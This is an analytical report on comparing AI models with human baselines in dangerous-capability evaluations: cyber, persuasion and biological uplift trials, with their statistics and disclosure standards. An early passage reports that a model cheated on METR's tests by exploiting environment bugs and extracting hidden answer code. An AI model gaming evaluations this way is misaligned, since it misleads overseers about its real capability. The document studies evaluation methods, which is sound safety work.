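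Humans have to be held to the same standard as the model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a bias it calls "anthropofabulation", which includes any scoring of machines against an "inflated conception of human competence". People's first drafts often need changes too, as one of METR's contractors showed.

Cheating by the model is harder to score. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

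| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

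All three rules have flaws. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, since real research has no hidden answer to extract. But breaking into a test environment is a sign of hacking skill, so a team evaluating cyber risk could reasonably treat the same attempt as a warning. Where there is time, closing the loophole and running the task again is better than using any of these rules.

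### Cyber comparisons with professionals

The university study came close to equal conditions. Professionals and agents looked for flaws in the same network of about 8,000 machines, working from identical virtual computers. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only its first ten, to match the time they had asked of the professionals. Each professional received a flat $2,000. The researchers scored each flaw by its severity and the technical skill needed to find and exploit it.

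The stronger of two ARTEMIS versions came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4 and just ahead of another with 90.0. The winner had done substantial scouting before receiving the virtual computer, so the agent might have come first under equal conditions. The agent's rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it is also second on seriousness alone and third on technical difficulty or the number of valid findings.

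About a fifth of the agent's reports were false, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. The published formula deducts nothing for false reports. Lin and colleagues note that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version beat only half of the professionals, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The conditions were also fairly equal but not very realistic. The university's security staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. This applied to both sides, but it may have helped the agents more, because ARTEMIS ran up to eight searches at once and did not need to avoid notice. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes one or two weeks. The group was too small for meaningful significance tests.

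The UK AI Security Institute's larger tests are realistically long but have no measured human result. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model later finished it in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts the improvement could be chance.

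The Institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours, but METR's coding tasks showed how far off such estimates can be. The figure also leaves out how often professionals would finish. The range therefore can't show whether the model is better than a professional. It does show that the model, once someone has given it a way in, can complete the whole sequence against a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If defenders noticed half of the failures and shut the attacker out, that chance would fall to about 46%, even if they did nothing to make each attempt harder.

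The Institute has timed experts on over a third of its self-contained challenges, but has only a few timings for the six that take eight hours or more. Other researchers use times from hacking competitions, where the organisers record how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge. If a typical team needs four hours and the fastest needs 40 minutes, a model that solves the challenge gets credit for a 40-minute task. Peters (2025) used such times in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* and agreed with a reader that they might help explain why the resulting horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

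*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with participants in an earlier RAND study, who had eight hours to work and chatbots from August 2025. Both the novices and the more technical participants almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking.

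These conditions were far from equal. The agents had newer models and could act on a computer directly, while the people had older models that could only advise them, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which resetting the target between runs would have prevented. The result is still useful as a realistic comparison, because a novice who wants to attack something now would use the agent, and we can infer little about that person from the earlier study's finding of no clear uplift.

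### Persuasion by professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models under both realistic and roughly equal conditions, against people with good reasons to try hard. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues they would argue about, had three weeks' notice, and earned £30 an hour for research, which averaged eight hours each. They held about five practice conversations. For each real conversation, they earned a bonus based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI, and the best performers shared prizes of up to £1,000. Unlike METR's contractors, the debaters gained nothing by giving up on a difficult case.

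Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person. The human debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, about 50 words every minute and a half, its lead disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Normally it wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation instead of 12.

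Whether AI is more persuasive than champion debaters therefore depends on which comparison the reader considers fair. Message for message, the two were about equal. In a text campaign, the AI would be more persuasive because nobody would slow it down. But campaign workers would also be somewhat faster than the debaters were, because they can paste in prepared answers. The researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the study, and debaters couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The 4.1 points may therefore overstate the AI's advantage over campaign workers.

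The study's other professionals were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The AI beat them by 5.9 points on political issues. In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers and the AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

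Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is the ratio of the two increases. The ratio of the total gifts is smaller. If people would have given 30 pence anyway, for example, the totals would be about 51 and 37 pence, a ratio of 1.4. The canvassers also had no paid preparation or practice conversations, so they had less chance than the debaters to get used to the format.

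Most of the effect on political opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The study's conditions also helped both the AI and the human persuaders, because participants were paid and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Strangers who receive an unexpected political message can stop replying, and messages of several hundred words might make them stop sooner.

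## Turning a comparison into a decision about risk

Evaluators can use a comparison with people to rule out a dangerous capability or to rule it in, which means concluding that the model has it. Most tests are much better at ruling capabilities out.

Suppose a harmful project requires someone to diagnose failed experiments, and the attacker can't do this without the model. If the model can't do it either, the project fails, however good the model is at everything else. A low score on one necessary step can therefore rule out a whole route to harm. A high score means only that the attacker has one fewer obstacle, since they could still fail at another step.

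### What ruling out requires

A low score is reassuring only if the attacker has no way around the missing skill. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that studies have to restrict participants to a particular route to be feasible, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

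The model also has to fall short of the skill level the task requires, which may be lower than an expert's. If experts score 60%, novices 10% and the model 40%, the model is well below the experts but could still help a novice a great deal. This result is evidence that the model can't replace an expert. To rule out help for novices, evaluators would need a model score close to what novices score alone, or good evidence that nobody below expert level can complete the task.

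Finally, elicitation has to be strong, or the model's score will be too low. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 teams of three for a January 2024 study and asked them to plan harmful uses of biology, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Access to a chatbot made no significant difference to their scores. But RAND noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' refusals, so it added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND took this as a sign that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. One team is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the others had not drawn out what the chatbots could do.

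### When a test result changes the decision

A developer never knows for certain whether a model is dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $L$ the loss from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and $C$ the cost of adding safeguards to a harmless one. Adding them is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability exceeds about 5%.

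Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Also suppose that 95% of dangerous models would beat experts on a certain test, but 60% of harmless models would too, because the test covers only part of what an attack requires.

| Result | Probability that the model is dangerous | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | Add safeguards |
| Model falls short of experts | 3% | Release without them |
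| Model beats experts | 28% | Add safeguards |

Beating the experts raises the probability a little, but the developer would have added safeguards anyway. Only the low score changes the decision.

That is why biology tests became less useful for judging risk when models overtook experts on most of them. METR describes how companies had relied on models doing worse than experts to help rule out risks. Once every new model does better than experts, the comparison gives the same uninformative result each time, and the developer in the example stays near 20% whatever it releases. The tests still show which of two models knows more, at least until both approach full marks.

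Harder questions can make it possible again to rule out a dangerous capability, but probably not for long. The METR post estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, $2.9 million. Models now beat most such tests within months, so this spending usually provides only brief reassurance.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's January 2024 study was an early attempt to measure directly how much a model helps people. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The questions came from unrelated scenarios so that nobody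 could combine the answers. Graders scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing which answers involved GPT-4.

With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though this may partly reflect longer answers, because people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's criterion, and it concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

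The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain therefore doesn't show that expertise helps people use AI. Neither group's GPT-4 could browse the web or run code, so the study probably understates what GPT-4 could have added with those tools.

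### The dispute over significance

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, for a total of 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a threshold of 0.05 would give a 92% chance of at least one significant result. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces this chance by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold to 0.001.

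The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and OpenAI's one-sided test, a threshold of 0.05 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average GPT-4 user ahead of 76% of the control group. For the same chance of detection at a threshold of 0.001, the effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the average user ahead of 88%.

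OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction for multiple comparisons. Citing that footnote, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many tests without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI's study had an obvious main question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, so he thought the correction was wrong and hid a real effect.

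Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks when he counted only scores of at least 8. He compared this to five coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. This exaggerates the evidence, because the same 50 experts did every task, and a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have improved all five results. On one task he highlighted, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, there would still be about a 17% chance of at least four of the five successes being in the GPT-4 group.

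OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, but it conceded part of the argument in its original paper. There it noted that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, whereas in a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Marcus is right that a study's main test needs no correction for the minor ones, but only if researchers name that test before they see the data. Otherwise they could choose total accuracy because it happened to be significant, which is the kind of selection the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus recommended a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would have settled this part of the dispute.

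It would not have settled whether a gain of 0.88 points is dangerous. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the answer, so the gain could come from a few people getting an early step right or from many people adding small details. OpenAI said it didn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

A small measured effect could still support a low risk rating. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with experts and novices, it rated the model's biological risk as Low because the uplift did not reach its threshold for Medium.

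Zhang and colleagues later found a large uplift on written questions, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI's small gains were real. Their result can't confirm those gains, though, because they tested much newer models. Active Site's inconclusive result leaves open whether such gains carry over to laboratory work.

### How many people a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

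$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \times [p_0(1 - p_0) + p_1(1 - p_1)]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator depends on how strict the test is. It equals 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The next is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 12%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0564 + 0.1056)}{0.06^2} \approx 350$$

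The trial therefore needs about 700 people in total, compared with the 153 in Active Site's.

The next table gives the number for other effects and for the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims.

| Rise in success rate | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to 9% | 1,200 | 2,050 |
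| 6% to 12% | 350 | 600 |
| 6% to 18% | 110 | 190 |
| 6% to 30% | 40 | 60 |

Effect size matters most because the formula divides by its square. Halving the gain from 6 points to 3 more than triples the number of people needed.

A 700-person version of Active Site's $1.9 million trial would cost nearly $9 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants. The true figure would be lower because, according to the METR post, most of the costs are fixed. Large trials can also be hazardous. OpenAI kept its sample small partly because every participant learns something about biological threats. Trials that use harmless stand-in tasks largely avoid that problem.

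### The smallest uplift that matters

"No significant difference" means that chance could plausibly have produced the observed gap. The AI may still have an effect, and a small trial may miss even a large one. To rule out a dangerous effect, evaluators need to decide how much uplift would matter and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that amount.

Suppose a developer decides that a gain of 6 percentage points would matter. The table shows five possible results.

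| Measured uplift | 95% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No | Uplift that matters ruled out |
| 4 points | −5 to 13 | No | Undecided |
| 3 points | 1 to 5 | Yes | Real uplift, but too small to matter |
| 8 points | 2 to 14 | Yes | Real uplift, possibly large enough to matter |
| 10 points | 7 to 13 | Yes | Uplift that matters ruled in |

The second of the two results at the top is compatible with twice the uplift that the developer considers dangerous, but a reader who looks only at significance would find it as reassuring as the first.

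The developer has to set the limit before the trial. Otherwise, it could wait for the results, choose 14 points because that is just above the second interval, and claim to have ruled out meaningful uplift. The limit should come from the threat model. If novices would make 10 attempts a year and the developer will accept at most one extra success per decade, the limit should be one extra success in 100 attempts, or 1 percentage point.

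No realistic trial could rule out an uplift that small. If 6% of people succeed without AI and the model truly adds nothing, researchers would need nearly 9,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of getting an interval that stays below 1 point. For a limit of 6 points, they would need about 250. When the limit is very low, developers have to rely partly on other evidence, such as whether the model gives correct advice at each step.

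Raising the significance level makes a trial less likely to miss a real effect but more likely to give a false alarm. Active Site's trial, which used a one-sided test at the 5% level, had a 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling of the success rate. Testing at the 20% level would have raised that chance to about 68%, while the 0.5% level in the trial guidelines would have lowered it to about 7%.

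That strict level protects readers from false claims of uplift. It would be a poor trigger for safeguards, because a trial of ordinary size would nearly always miss the danger. Researchers can publish the estimate and its interval, as the guidelines also recommend, and let the developer act on weaker evidence than a scientist would require to claim a discovery.

### Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4

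By 2025, few companies were running such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had run such tests in 2024, so the list presumably covers only recent models.

Anthropic's participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

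With nine people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. At that size, the average person with Claude would outscore 92% of the control group. A trial this small can detect a very large uplift but can't reliably rule out a moderate one.

The uncertainty is just as large when a developer expresses the result as a ratio. In a hypothetical trial, nine people with a model average 60% and nine without it average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. The ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.9. If the developer had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.5 was acceptable, the estimate would be under the limit, but the developer could not rule out an unacceptable uplift because the interval extends above 2.5.

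A ratio of graded scores also does not measure how much more often attacks would succeed. A plan that scores twice as high may be no more likely to work if it still contains a fatal mistake, but much more likely if the improvement removed the last one.

Anthropic considered the trial along with other evidence. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also covers expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and several tests of virology and other biology. Anthropic says that improved performance on its evaluations meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop weapons. It treated this uncertainty as enough reason to release the model with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, as a precaution, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

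### CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

Anthropic later made firmer judgements about known weapons and less certain ones about novel weapons. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold for help with known weapons, because it could give specific information useful even to experts. The summary also reports that Anthropic's policy now puts less emphasis on results that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

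An overall assessment can use evidence that no single test captures, but it makes it harder for outsiders to identify a result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

For the next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, as not reached. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the models' system card, the company called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can give such help without reaching CB-2, which requires that it could stand in for world-leading specialists.

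In September, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly by comparing it with what specialists would expect from a colleague. Expert red-teamers found weaknesses in its strategic judgement, its ideas, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

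*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review found no sign that any third party had checked the biological and chemical findings before release, although Anthropic had shared a similar version of the model with outsiders to assess other risks.

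The same review questions a task on designing RNA sequences, in which Anthropic compared the model with people. The people could spend two to three hours on it, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but their own prices imply a larger gap. The tokens cost $50, while two to three hours of a person's time at $150 to $250 an hour cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much. This leaves out the cost of the computing hardware the model could use. A low score by the model on such a small budget is weak evidence for ruling out CB-2.

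Anthropic can compare a new release with an earlier model when the new release is not its strongest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

This shortcut avoids a new round of human testing, but it depends on the earlier judgement being correct, as does OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3. "Overall" is also a loose standard, because a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger in biology.

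### What developers should disclose

The outside reviewers could spot the gap in resources only because Anthropic had published the limits for both the people and the model. McCaslin and colleagues call for this kind of detail in the STREAM standard's checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks.

| Subject | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| The people tested | Who they were and how evaluators recruited them |
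| Their scores | Summary statistics, and any differences between the human test and the AI's |
| Their performance | How evaluators drew it out |
| No human baseline | Why one was unsuitable or not feasible, and what the report uses instead |
| The decision | Which results would rule the capability in or out |
| The conclusion | What evidence would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered this beforehand |

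The checklist also covers how much time staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. The time matters because a developer with two days between the last test and the launch is unlikely to reconsider a baseline.

STREAM mainly covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. The 2026 guidelines for trials fill much of that gap. They point out that reports often omit the model version, the prompts and settings, and how researchers checked that participants followed the rules. Unless a report describes those checks, readers can't tell whether the control group worked without AI.

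The guidelines tie the strength of a claim to how far outsiders can check it. At the lowest level, researchers state which practices they followed. At the second, they share data and materials, and at the third, an independent party verifies them. The highest level requires evidence that the finding holds up when others repeat the analysis or the study. A company that publishes only a summary of its own trial would be at the lowest level at best, and should limit the strength of its claim to match.

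Some details, such as the tasks themselves or a list of what the best plans got right, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. The number of participants, their qualifications and the time they had are rarely dangerous to publish. But a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that model reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project.

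### Trials every six months

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, far too little time for a laboratory trial. The METR post therefore proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps two a year, while developers continue to run quick tests on every model. It describes a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage such a study, as a bigger obstacle than money.

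Even two trials a year would lag well behind new models. Anthropic alone issued four system cards between May 28 and September 1, 2026. Active Site published its paper almost eight months after its trial began. With the same delay and a new trial every six months, the latest published result would be for models that researchers had chosen 8 to 14 months earlier. Cutting the delay to four months would reduce this to 4 to 10 months.

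An old trial result can still help evaluators interpret the quick tests. Suppose a trial finds that a model scoring 50% on a benchmark raises novices' success by 10 percentage points. If the next model scores 70%, the developer has reason to expect at least as much uplift and can strengthen its safeguards without waiting for another trial. This works only while the benchmark still separates the models. If both score 97%, the developer can infer little about the newer one from the trial.

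If developers keep old versions available, each trial should also include a model from the previous trial, so that researchers can separate progress in AI from changes in the participants. Several models can share one control group. With 350 people in each group, testing three models would take 2,100 participants if each model had its own control group, but only 1,400 if they shared one.

The METR post also suggests a continuous trial for periods when developers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting people and give each new group the latest models. This would shorten the wait for results, but each model might have too few users to give a clear result.

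The proposal depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds dangerous uplift from a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards, provided it has already built and tested them. The METR post recommends starting that work before any trial shows a need for it, since safeguards can take months to develop. Six months without adequate safeguards would add about 0.045 successful attacks under the earlier starting assumptions for novices, who added 0.09 a year.

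Developers can't correct a mistake this way after releasing an open-weight model, so trial results that arrive six months after the release can inform only the next decision. A developer that can't rule out dangerous uplift with its existing evidence should therefore postpone an open-weight release until a trial is complete.
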